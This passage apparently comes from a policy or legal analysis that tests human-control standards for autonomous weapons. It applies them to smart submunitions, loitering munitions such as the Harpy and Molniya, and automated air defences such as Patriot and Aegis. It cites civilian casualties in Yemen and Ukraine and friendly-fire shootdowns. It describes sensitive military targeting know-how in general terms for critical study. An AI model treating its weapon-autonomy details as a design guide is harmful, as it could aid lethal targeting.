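The short search is a limited safeguard because traffic also moves between the last look at the road and the start of the search. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers 67 metres during a four-second search, but it covers a kilometre if a minute passes before the search begins. Longer ranges increase this delay. *Diehl presents anti-armour and scatter-mine payload solutions for PULS* (Molinelli, 2025) describes a proposal to put five SMArt submunitions in a rocket that can fly 150 kilometres, whereas BONUS has a range of about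 35 kilometres.

The calculation also leaves out people on foot and civilians close to a real tank. Each Skeet fires a ring of 16 smaller slugs around the main one, so it can hit people and unarmoured vehicles over a wider area.

### What each standard would allow

With all three weapons, engineers choose the target profile, the attackers choose the place, the time and the number of shells or bombs, and the submunition selects which vehicle to strike. That selection is part of SMArt's purpose, since Wich presents the weapon as suitable for small areas where the attacker does not know the coordinates of individual targets.

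People can anticipate roughly where the search will happen, that it will last seconds, and that each submunition can fire only once. Gravity ends the search, whereas a drone needs a timer or a software boundary to limit its search. But the commander cannot know for certain what will be in the search area when the submunitions arrive, and cannot intervene after firing.

BONUS fails a strict test of direct control. Somebody approves firing the gun, but nobody approves the strike on a particular vehicle or can stop it. A radio link would help little, because an operator would have under four seconds to look at a picture, recognise a bus and send an order. Engineers could make the tank-hunting drone in the valley comply by adding a link, but they could not make BONUS comply without turning it into a different weapon, so strict direct control bars it outright. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's five-level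 scale, it belongs at the level they would never allow.

Under a looser test, the order to fire might count as approval of the whole attack. BONUS would pass, but so would the valley drone, so the test would add little to the requirement of control over effects.

Control over effects can allow the weapon. A commander who knows how the sensors behave can predict what the submunitions will hit, and limit the harm from their mistakes, over a stretch of desert that reconnaissance has just shown to be free of civilians. The commander can do neither over the busy road. The ICRC's more detailed rules give similar results. Tanks are military objectives by nature, the submunitions destroy themselves, and live supervision is not feasible in four seconds. The ICRC might still expect an army to use a weapon it can supervise if one is available. It would also confine autonomous weapons to places without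 civilians, and an expected number of 0.064 does not show that a place has none, so somebody would have to check the area for civilians.

American policy evidently permits such weapons. In April 2018, while the first version of the directive was in force, the US Army awarded a $71 million contract for 1,250 BONUS shells, according to The Monitor's *United States*. The purchase does not show how officials classified the shells. The directive excludes unguided munitions, and the BONUS shell has no guidance, so a literal reading might exempt it. That would be odd, because its submunitions select and attack targets just as the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon describes. If the directive does apply, a commander can exercise judgment when planning the attack, and the weapon easily stays within a time limit.

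The British standard should permit it too, because choosing the target profile and the aim point both count as setting limits on the weapon. That holds even if the submunitions use no AI and so fall outside JSP 936.

### Firing at an identified column

If an observer sees ten enemy tanks halted on a desert track and gunners fire BONUS shells at them, this could be a semi-autonomous use under the American directive. Firing the same shells at a junction in the hope that some tanks are passing would be an autonomous use.

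The UN definition is harder to apply, because it depends on what a weapon can do, and BONUS can select and attack vehicles by itself wherever the gunners aim it. Its sensors contain only a general profile of armoured vehicles, so if an eleventh tank belonging to the gunners' own side drove into the circle, the submunitions could attack it as readily as the other ten.

BONUS probably remains an autonomous weapon even when gunners fire it at an identified column, because it would be strange if the same shell met the definition under one order to fire but not another. The chair's explanation of a "specific group of targets" in the United Nations transcript does not settle the matter, and the argument for excluding this attack is that the column fits that explanation, since the attackers identified it themselves.

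Its anti-tank purpose does not exclude it from the definition either. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS specified that a weapon could fall within the definition even if used only to damage or destroy objects. The version adopted in September refers to engagement that results in loss of life, and a strike on a tank can easily kill its crew.

Identifying the column matters more for the legal duty to verify targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) argues that this duty concerns the particular object an attacker strikes, so people cannot complete it at activation if the weapon has not yet selected that object. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* agrees but adds that people can complete the duty before launch if they have already selected the target.

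With the halted column, the observer has verified all ten tanks, so which one a submunition hits does not affect the duty. At the unobserved junction, only the sensor checks the individual vehicle. The ICRC would require the commander to complete the assessment before firing, which in practice means ensuring that nothing else in the search area could trigger a strike. An identified column therefore makes it much easier to show control over effects, even if the weapon is still autonomous under the UN definition.

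### A treaty that drew the line elsewhere

States had already decided which of these weapons to ban, without using a test of human control. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008 in response to bombs that scatter explosives over a wide area and leave many unexploded. The convention bans cluster munitions, but its definition excludes a weapon that meets all five conditions in this table. The results in the table are from Jenzen-Jones.

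| Condition | SMArt 155 | BONUS | CBU-105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | 6–7 kg | 6.5 kg | 3.4 kg |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
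| Banned as a cluster munition | No | No | Yes |

None of the conditions concerns who chooses the target or whether anyone can stop the attack. The single-target condition even favours autonomy, because a submunition that finds a vehicle by itself can meet it, while a simple bomblet that explodes wherever it lands cannot.

This is some evidence that states once regarded autonomous target selection as a way to protect civilians. But they were comparing these submunitions with bomblets that do not select targets, so the treaty does not show that its parties would prefer BONUS to a weapon that a person can supervise.

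Critics quoted by Jenzen-Jones consider the limits on number and weight largely arbitrary, because neither has been shown to prevent indiscriminate effects or reduce the danger from unexploded submunitions. The CBU-105 meets neither limit, although Jenzen-Jones rates it the most precisely delivered of the five weapons he assessed. He adds that an army limited to fewer submunitions per shell may fire more shells.

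The critics have a strong case on weight but a weaker one on the number of submunitions. Gunners must fire 20 BONUS shells to release 40 submunitions, and they can stop if an observer reports a bus after the third shot. A pilot who drops one CBU-105 releases all 40 at once. The treaty's limit on number therefore gives people more chances to exercise control, although its drafters were not trying to regulate human control.

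The Convention on Cluster Munitions bars Britain from possessing the CBU-105 but not the United States, which has not joined it. The two countries' different terms for the human role do not cause this difference.

### The CBU-105 in Iraq and Yemen

American forces used the CBU-105 in Iraq in 2003. Near Kirkuk that April, John Knight, an air force controller on the ground, called for 16 of them against vehicles, guns and troops along a four-kilometre ridge. Knight later said that they destroyed more targets than 16 ordinary bombs could have, and that they had a "zero dud rate". Jenzen-Jones rejects the dud claim because it contradicts the evidence from real use.

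The record in Yemen is much worse. A Saudi-led coalition carried out at least 23 attacks there with various cluster munitions between 2015 and 2017, according to The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. By May 2016, Human Rights Watch (2016) had documented at least six airstrikes with the CBU-105, at least three of which left canisters on the ground with Skeets still attached. The United States had exported the bomb on the basis that less than 1% of its submunitions would fail to explode. After a strike on a compound near Sanaa, a guard reported seeing at least 20 unexploded Skeets, half the number in one bomb.

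In December 2015, aircraft attacked the port of al-Hayma, which Houthi forces and the Yemeni coast guard shared with fishermen. Witnesses told Human Rights Watch (2016) that the wind carried some of the parachutes towards a village 1.5 kilometres away. Explosions there wounded a 15-year-old boy, a four-year-old girl and her mother, who lost part of a leg. It is unclear whether the Skeets mistook something in the village for a vehicle or exploded for another reason. Either way, the attackers did not keep the weapon's effects within the port. Jenzen-Jones notes that parachutes make submunitions more vulnerable to wind, while BONUS uses small wings partly to avoid this.

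Other strikes raise doubts about the choice of target. The bombs at al-Amar fell on the weekly market day and wounded at least two civilians, according to hospital staff. The nearest military site was two to three kilometres away. Human Rights Watch found no damaged or destroyed armoured vehicles at any of the CBU-105 strike sites it documented. Saudi Arabia admitted using the weapon once, "against vehicles", and denied using it indiscriminately.

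A rule of direct control would have banned the weapon and so prevented all these attacks. Control over effects would have forbidden dropping it upwind of a village or beside a market, and those decisions have no good defence under the American and British standards either. But a restriction on use works only if the user follows it. American export terms already prohibited using the CBU-105 where civilians were known to be present. After the Amran strike in February 2016, a spokesman for Textron, the manufacturer, said that dropping it too close to civilians was "not supposed to happen".

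An outright ban also has limits, since the convention did not bind Saudi Arabia, which had not joined it. The ban may still have had some influence. The United Arab Emirates, a coalition member with its own CBU-105s, told campaigners in April 2016 that it was not using them in Yemen because the convention banned them.

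## Loitering munitions under the three standards

Loitering munitions are drones that circle until a target appears and then dive into it. Some can search for hours, whereas a BONUS submunition searches for about four seconds. The name describes only how the weapon flies. An operator watching video or the weapon's own software may pick the target, and some models offer both options.

### Three modes of attack

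In the first mode, an operator picks the target on video. The Harop, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), works this way. It flies by itself to a holding area its crew chose before launch and circles there while its camera sends back pictures. The operator selects a target and orders the attack. If a bus pulls up beside the target, the operator can call off the dive and use the same Harop for another attempt. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) gives its endurance as nine hours. FlightGlobal gives six, as does Fenix Insight's *Harop*, which also lists a range of 1,000 kilometres.

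In the second mode, the operator picks the target, and software follows it in the video and steers the munition through the final approach. The attack can therefore succeed even if jamming cuts the radio link in the last seconds. The makers of the Polish Warmate advertise a "fully autonomous attack mode", but it works only on targets that someone has already selected. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, list the Warmate's range as 30 kilometres and its endurance as 60 minutes.

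In the third mode, the weapon searches an area and strikes whatever fits its target profile. The Harpy, an older IAI design, flies to a loitering area, searches for radar signals in frequency bands that its crew specified beforehand, and dives at the source if it finds a match. If the radar shuts down, the Harpy can break off and resume circling. The crew decides to destroy enemy radars in that area during that period, but not which ones. Bode and Watts report that IAI advertises an endurance of nine hours and a communication range of 200 kilometres. IAI still markets the Harpy as a "fully autonomous" weapon (*HARPY*, 2025), although in the early 2000s it developed a data link that lets an operator designate targets remotely.

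The Mini Harpy carries both a camera and a radar seeker, and IAI offers it with both "man in the loop" and fully autonomous modes. It has a range of 100 kilometres. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) lists an endurance of one hour, while the company's website lists at least 80 minutes.

The second and third modes differ in what the operator picks. An operator who picks one truck on a screen is using the second mode, while one who picks a petrol station and lets the software choose a target there is using a small-scale version of the third.

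### What Bode and Watts found

International security researchers Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. They also studied how armies used such weapons in Libya, in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh and in Ukraine.

All 24 models apparently had some ability to navigate by themselves. Makers advertised most of them as having a human in the loop, and a majority reportedly let the operator abort a strike. At least eight seemed to have software for recognising targets or other objects, and 14 could carry a fragmentation warhead designed for use against people.

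Bode and Watts concluded that the weapons they examined appear to have a "latent capability" to select and strike targets without further human action. They argued that automation has already reduced the quality of human control over particular attacks. Their main concerns were growing uncertainty about when and where a strike will happen, the use of these weapons against people and in populated areas, and wide-area effects.

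The study is better evidence about design than about use. It relies on public material, much of it advertising, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that they could not verify the makers' claims. Recognition software does not make a weapon autonomous, because the same software can highlight vehicles for an operator to choose from. An army might therefore be able to use the eight models in the third mode, but the study does not establish that any of them find and attack targets without an operator.

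Their recommendations combine both versions of human control. They urge states to keep "real-time, direct human assessment" of each target, which would rule out the third mode. But they also want limits on how long and how widely these weapons can operate, and a ban on using them as autonomous weapons in populated areas. The ban would be unnecessary if a person always had to assess each target.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

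Reports that an autonomous weapon had already hunted people drew worldwide attention in 2021. The reports concerned the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor Turkish drone with a range of 10 kilometres and a flight time of 30 minutes. They were based on a single paragraph in a UN report of more than 500 pages, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021).

The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces a paragraph that attributes attacks on supply convoys and retreating fighters to uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapon carried out any particular strike. The paragraph also says that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and calls this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

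A drone that attacks without a data connection does not necessarily choose its own target. Someone may, for instance, have entered the target's coordinates, a function that the manufacturer, STM, advertised in 2018. The panel's word "find" suggests that the drone can do more than attack set coordinates, but the panel did not explicitly say that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in an autonomous mode. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the panel's report does not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

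STM's chief executive said the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. Before the UN report, the company had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its description of the drone, not the drone itself. If they are right, the denial is weak evidence about what the Kargu-2 can do. But even if it can attack autonomously, an operator may have controlled it in Libya, so its autonomous use there is possible but unproven.

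### Evidence from Ukraine

The second mode is well established in Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that until recently machine vision was used on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had chosen.

The evidence for the third mode is now better than it was in Libya. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone called the Molniya killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Meduza, Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of that drone and others of the same type and found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed the civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

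Each drone contained a small Nvidia computer. The computer in the drone that struck the petrol station was unencrypted, so experts could read its stored images of the terrain, which the drone could have used to stay on course. They said the code also showed which kinds of targets the developers had trained it to recognise. The investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the software then chose an object there, such as a propane tank. Meduza does not report the Molniya's range or endurance.

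The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end of its flight. Reporters also photographed the computers in two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Three days before the strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) had reported on AI-controlled Molniyas over the city.

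It is less certain what the software selected in this attack. *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (CNN Brasil, 2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, so the deaths do not show that the software misidentified a person or a civilian object. The account of how the drone worked also comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia. The account may well be right, but outsiders have confirmed only part of it.

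The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports that operators had directed the drone towards a specific place. If the account is right, people still made the most important choice. Whoever sent the drone to a petrol station in a city had to consider the civilians there, whatever object the software was going to pick.

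Ukraine has experimented with the third mode too. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) relays a *New Scientist* interview with the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi about a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Kokhanovskyi says the drones lost contact with their operators on entering a set area, then found and attacked targets by themselves. People later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. This is a developer's account, and the damage found afterwards does not show which weapon caused it. The technology is not widely used. Meduza adds that in 2026 Ukraine was testing AI in Russian-occupied Crimea that selects its own targets, and that nobody had reported deaths from those attacks by late August.

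AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, makes a similar distinction for Russia's longer-range weapons. It describes Russia as already using drones and missiles that lock on automatically and keep homing after losing contact. It relies on reports from Ukrainian intelligence for weapons that search for and choose their own targets.

None of these cases is documented as an hours-long search over a large region. Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode, although IAI advertises its "unmatched mission success in combat". The best-documented case, in Zaporizhzhia, apparently involved a choice among objects at one site.

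### The three standards applied to each mode

The table applies each standard to a munition aimed at vehicles or equipment, and splits human control into its two versions.

| Mode | Human judgment (US) | Direct control | Control over effects | Human involvement (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator picks the target on video | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted if the operator can see enough to limit the harm | Permitted |
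| Operator picks the target and software completes the approach | Permitted | Permitted, but a strict version requires a way to abort | Permitted if the software reliably stays on the chosen object | Permitted |
| Weapon searches an area and strikes what fits its profile | Permitted, normally after senior review | Barred unless a person can approve or stop each strike | Permitted only with tight limits on target, time and area | Permitted if limits set in advance give meaningful control over effects |

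The first mode is the easiest to permit, but an operator with a video link may still not understand the picture. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов*, quotes an admiring description of Ukrainian software that spots a target a kilometre away and marks it with a box when the operator may not see the target at all. An operator who attacks whatever is in the box without being able to tell what it is exercises too little judgment for the British standard, and the display may not allow enough judgment for the American one.

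In the second mode, if control requires a way to abort throughout the dive, the drone would have to break off whenever jamming cut its link. That would remove the main advantage of letting software finish the attack. A more moderate rule could require a working link when the operator selects the target and let the software continue only for a short time after that. Control over effects depends instead on whether the software can stay on the right truck when another one passes in front of it.

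The standards differ sharply only on the third mode, because limits set before launch can satisfy the American and British standards but not direct control. A Harpy without a data link can work only in this mode, so direct control bars it. The Mini Harpy can also work with an operator, so direct control only restricts how an army uses it.

Under the American directive, the Mini Harpy would normally need senior review if the Pentagon intended crews to ever use its autonomous mode, even if they usually picked the targets themselves. Under the UN characterization, which depends on what a weapon can do, the Mini Harpy would probably count as autonomous in either mode.

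A munition that searched for people would also fall under the separate ban that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes, however small the area it searched.

### Why searching is the hard case

*Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says that more mobile and complex weapons can leave users unsure exactly where and when an attack will take place. When a weapon searches for a long time, that uncertainty can last for hours and cover a whole district.

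Imagine a munition that recognises tanks by heat and shape and searches 1,000 square kilometres, an area 40 kilometres long and 25 wide. At the density used earlier for submunitions, two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the number exposed is:

2 × 1,000 = 2,000, compared with 0.064 for one BONUS submunition

This leaves out vehicles that enter the area during the search. The munition can hit only one object, but it could misidentify any of the many it scans. Suppose it scans each of the 2,000 vehicles once, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mistaking each for a tank, and finds no real tank first. If the errors are independent, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is about 86%. A sensor with the same error rate would be very unlikely to make that mistake during one four-second search in the countryside.

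A narrow target profile can partly offset this. An anti-radar munition would ignore almost all the 2,000 vehicles, because ordinary cars and trucks do not transmit signals like those of an air defence radar. It could therefore search a much larger area than the tank hunter with less risk of attacking the wrong kind of object.

But a good profile contains no information about what is near the target. A radar on a truck travelling at 40 kilometres per hour can be 20 kilometres away after half an hour. The commander may have checked the places where radars stood at launch and still know nothing about the place where the munition finds one.

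### One anti-radar munition, two missions

In this example, a commander uses a munition like the Harpy, with a radar seeker but no camera or data link. Reconnaissance has found an air defence battery on a bare hill, with no civilians within two kilometres. The commander loads the frequency band of the battery's radar and sets a search circle with a radius of one kilometre around the battery. The flight there takes twenty minutes, and the munition may then search for ten minutes before it must disable itself.

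This could count as a semi-autonomous use under the American directive, as does firing a homing missile at a chosen warship beyond the horizon. The operator has selected one radar, and because of the circle and the timing, the munition will probably find no other match. The British standard should also permit the mission, because a commander has set the limits for this attack. The standard of control over effects should permit it too, because the commander knows where the strike will happen and roughly what else is there.

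Whether the munition meets a standard of direct control depends on what the rule requires. A person has approved an attack on this particular radar, which may satisfy a rule that requires only approval. The munition fails a rule that requires a way to stop the attack, because nobody can call it back. It would meet that rule if it had a data link that worked for the whole flight.

The battery's crew may switch off the radar when they notice the attack. The munition then resumes circling, as a Harpy can, and looks for another signal. Without the one-kilometre circle and the ten-minute limit, an attack on a known radar could become a search for any radar.

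Now suppose the commander sends the same munition to search the 1,000 square kilometres for six hours and attack any radar in several frequency bands. In the fifth hour it detects a radar on a truck parked beside a hospital. The radar is a military objective, so the munition has correctly identified a lawful target type. But the signal contains no information about the hospital, and the commander assessed the danger to civilians five hours earlier, when the truck was somewhere else. For that assessment to cover this strike, it would have had to include every place in the region where such a truck might stop.

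The American standard might still allow the mission after senior review, because the munition stays within the time and area the commander intended. The main obstacle would be international humanitarian law. Setting the parameters counts as involvement under the British standard, but the Ministry of Defence would struggle to show meaningful control over effects in an inhabited region. The ICRC's requirement for control over effects would rule out the mission there, but might permit a similar search over a closed stretch of sea where only enemy warships could be present. A rule requiring direct control would prohibit both searches.

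Different limits would make the two missions pass:

| Limit | Attack on the known site | Six-hour search of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The signal of the radar that reconnaissance found | Military radars whose signals differ clearly from those of civilian ones |
| Time | Ten minutes over the site, then self-disablement | Short periods, each needing fresh permission |
| Area | A circle of one kilometre around the site | Only places that people have recently checked and found empty of civilians |
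| Recall | Needed only if direct control requires a way to stop the attack | A working link, with self-disablement if the link fails |

The limits on the regional search are meant to satisfy control over effects. They should also meet the American and British standards, which might accept looser limits. In addition to these limits, direct control requires an operator to approve each strike or be able to stop it.

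People could apply the area limit by marking the permitted places on a digital map before launch. Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish-made drone relied on a human-drawn map when it picked and struck its own target. But a map cannot show a family that has just set up camp in a permitted zone, so somebody would have to keep checking the ground.

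A data link alone would not solve this either. The munition has no camera, so its operator would learn only the radar's frequency and position. To know about the hospital, the operator would need a map of protected buildings or pictures from another drone. Without either, the operator could stop the attack, and so would have direct control over it, but would still know little about its effects.

Each permission to attack could last half an hour. Before each period, an operator would look at new reconnaissance and send a short signal to renew the search. If no signal arrived, the munition would stop attacking and disable itself, so no strike would rely on a permission more than half an hour old. These signals would need much less radio traffic than constant video, but enemy jamming could still end the search early and waste the munition. An army that bought the weapon because jamming had made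 its other drones useless would have good reason to resist this rule.

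## Automated air defence under the three standards

An automated air defence system waits for targets to come to it, whereas a loitering munition may search for hours before it finds one. Once a target appears, the air defence system often has to fire within seconds. Its crew knows roughly where any engagement will happen, but may have no time to think about a particular one.

### From radar contact to firing

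The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a last line of defence for many warships and some bases. Aegis connects a warship's radars, computers and weapons, and can reportedly track more than a hundred targets at once. Patriot is a land-based missile system that defends a wider area against aircraft and missiles.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) explains that these air defence systems all work in much the same way. A radar detects an object, and a computer calculates its course and speed and checks whether it is in airspace where the crew allows firing. Many systems also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Software then classifies the object, for instance as an aircraft or a type of missile, and ranks it against other threats.

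The target profile is therefore mostly a pattern of movement, plus the lack of an IFF reply. Programmers cannot make it too exact, because a missile that flew a little slower than expected or came from an unusual angle would get through. A looser profile matches more missiles but also more aircraft.

What people do next depends on the mode:

| Mode | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
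| Manual | Detects and tracks objects | Choose each target and launch the weapon |
| Semi-automatic | Also classifies objects and recommends targets | Approve each launch |
| Automatic | Fires at whatever matches the profile within set limits | Switch the mode on beforehand, supervise, and stop an attack if necessary |

In automatic mode, a Patriot system can fire without further human action once its crew has put it into "ready" status, but the crew can still veto an engagement. Bode and Watts point out that a requirement for human approval can amount to much the same thing, because an operator who formally has to approve each launch may in practice get only a few seconds to object.

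### How much time people have

Close-in defences such as the Phalanx work at ranges of around 15 kilometres. If a radar detects a missile at that distance, flying straight at the ship at 680 metres per second, the time until it arrives is:

15,000 ÷ 680 ≈ 22 seconds

Several close-in systems reportedly need about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. By then the missile has flown about 4 kilometres and is 16 seconds from the ship. The ship needs some of those seconds for its shots to reach the missile, and more if the first burst misses. An operator who took ten seconds to check the screen would leave six for this. If eight missiles arrived together, the operator would have less than three seconds for each.

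An attentive operator might still notice an obvious mistake in that time and press a button. But there is no time to call headquarters or check a list of civilian flights, so somebody has to do that before the missile appears.

### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot under each standard

The American standard allows automatic mode, because a commander can exercise judgment in deciding that the threat justifies switching it on and in setting its limits. The British standard also allows it, because it accepts both live supervision and limits set in advance. In 2014 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that the Phalanx was one of a few defensive systems that acquired their own targets, but that a person had to authorise the release of weapons. If the Phalanx is in automatic mode, that authorisation has to cover missiles nobody has detected yet.

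Direct control allows automatic mode if it requires only a chance to stop each attack, which Amoroso and Tamburrini accept as enough for defending places with people in them. A stricter rule requiring approval of every shot would forbid automatic mode but not the weapons themselves, since crews can also operate them manually.

Control over effects is easiest to achieve on the open sea, because the system defends a small area around the ship, missiles are military objectives by nature, and commanders can often establish that no civilian aircraft are near. The same settings could be unacceptable close to an airport. Whether a system meets this standard depends more on what else might fly into range than on whether an operator can react in time.

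American law comes close to requiring direct human control of one class of these weapons, ballistic missile defences. According to Bode and Watts, since 1987 it has forbidden them from using lethal force without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". But nobody has defined such a decision. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for many years, thinks that in practice the rule requires little more than "a warm body" at the console.

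It is less clear whether these systems count as autonomous weapons at the UN. The Singaporean research school RSIS (2025) noted that base defences that strike missiles, rockets or mortars by themselves could meet the expert group's working definition. The version that states adopted in September 2026 refers to loss of life, and shooting down a missile normally kills nobody. But it also depends on what a weapon can do, so it probably covers a system that can shoot down crewed aircraft.

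### Why some defences avoid senior review

The American directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review if the attack leaves little time to respond, the target is equipment and an operator can intervene. These conditions suggest that the weapons are exempt because a system such as a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles raises fewer questions than a drone that searches a province. The original 2012 wording from the Department of Defense covered only "local defense" of bases and vehicles with people in them.

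The 2023 version extended the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, provided it fired only at equipment. The robot could be moving through enemy territory, where its surroundings would be much harder to predict than a base's.

Restricting targets to equipment also protects people less than it seems to, because aircraft count as equipment and can have people aboard. The requirement that an operator be able to stop an engagement matters most when software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, but it helps only if the operator realises that the software is wrong.

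### Singapore's example and Norway's reply

At the UN on September 1, 2026, Singapore used air defence to argue against requiring that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. It described threats that arrive within seconds and said a person facing them was unlikely to have the "cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully", according to the UN transcript.

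Norway replied that people would need to be able to act on a judgment only when the law required one, including when circumstances changed.

An imagined ship makes the two positions easier to compare. At 14:00 the commander checks the surrounding airspace and switches on automatic mode. At 14:20 a medical helicopter takes off nearby, and at 14:25 a missile appears. The law requires the commander to take account of the helicopter at 14:20, which leaves five minutes to block the system from firing into part of the sky or return to manual mode. The missile's appearance probably raises no new legal question about whether to shoot it down. Norway's rule would require a working off switch and good information about air traffic, but not a person who can make a decision in the time a missile takes to arrive.

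Singapore's objection is stronger if the helicopter and the missile appear together, because the commander then has a reason to reassess but no time to do it. Norway's rule would seem to forbid automatic mode wherever that is reasonably likely, unless the crew can keep the weapon from firing towards the helicopter. A navy would reply that it cannot leave a crew undefended because a helicopter might take off, and that the law requires only feasible precautions. The disagreement is therefore about how unlikely it must be that other aircraft will appear before a commander may switch the system on.

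### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot display showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no answer and fired in self-defence.

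The British inquiry found many contributing causes:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded one of the IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used.
- The profile in the Patriot computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so it was broad enough to match a descending jet.
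- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace.

It also criticised the rules of engagement, the aircraft's route and the instructions for flying without IFF.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, almost three times as long as in the missile example. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and found no negligence.

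Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries of the same type could make the same mistake.

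Central Command's public summary did not explain the misidentification, and the military disciplined nobody. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the summary gave no details.

It is not entirely clear how automatic these engagements were. Bode and Watts write that American forces used Patriot in automatic mode during the war, but the official accounts describe a crew launching one missile and a command centre ordering other launches. In either case, people could have held fire.

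Patriot also performed well in its main role. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. The missiles caused no deaths or damage among coalition forces.

Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so a system could make very few mistakes per sortie and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fired. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, about one per 20,500 sorties. Those two shootdowns made up 18% of its eleven engagements.

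An operator who knows this should be suspicious of a lone alarm. The Patriot crews had learned the opposite in training, because the army had designed their largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, which would require new displays, software and training. It also recommended fixing the IFF problems, sharing more information between air defences and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

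Supervision therefore allowed the crews to stop an attack but did not give them good grounds for doing so. If the current standards had applied in 2003, both engagements might have satisfied a simple rule of direct control. The American and British standards are harder to meet because they require the display and training to allow real judgment. Control over effects depends on whether commanders could rely on the broad missile profile in airspace full of friendly jets, and the evidence suggests that they could not.

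### The Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis air defence system, but its crew identified the aircraft and its captain decided to fire.

In Bode and Watts's account, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. The crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. They took its silence after several radio warnings as a sign of hostility, but the airliner's pilots were probably not monitoring those channels.

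Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the captain heard that it was descending, and nobody senior checked the display. The confusion may have arisen because the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier.

The frigate USS Sides had the same radar data as the USS Vincennes but no Aegis. Its captain did not fire, because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed, since people were responsible for identifying the type of aircraft. The investigation considered combat stress a probable factor in the Vincennes crew's mistake.

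The crew also had a recent reason not to wait. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark had tracked an Iraqi jet for an hour without firing, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The navy then gave its captains more freedom to shoot first.

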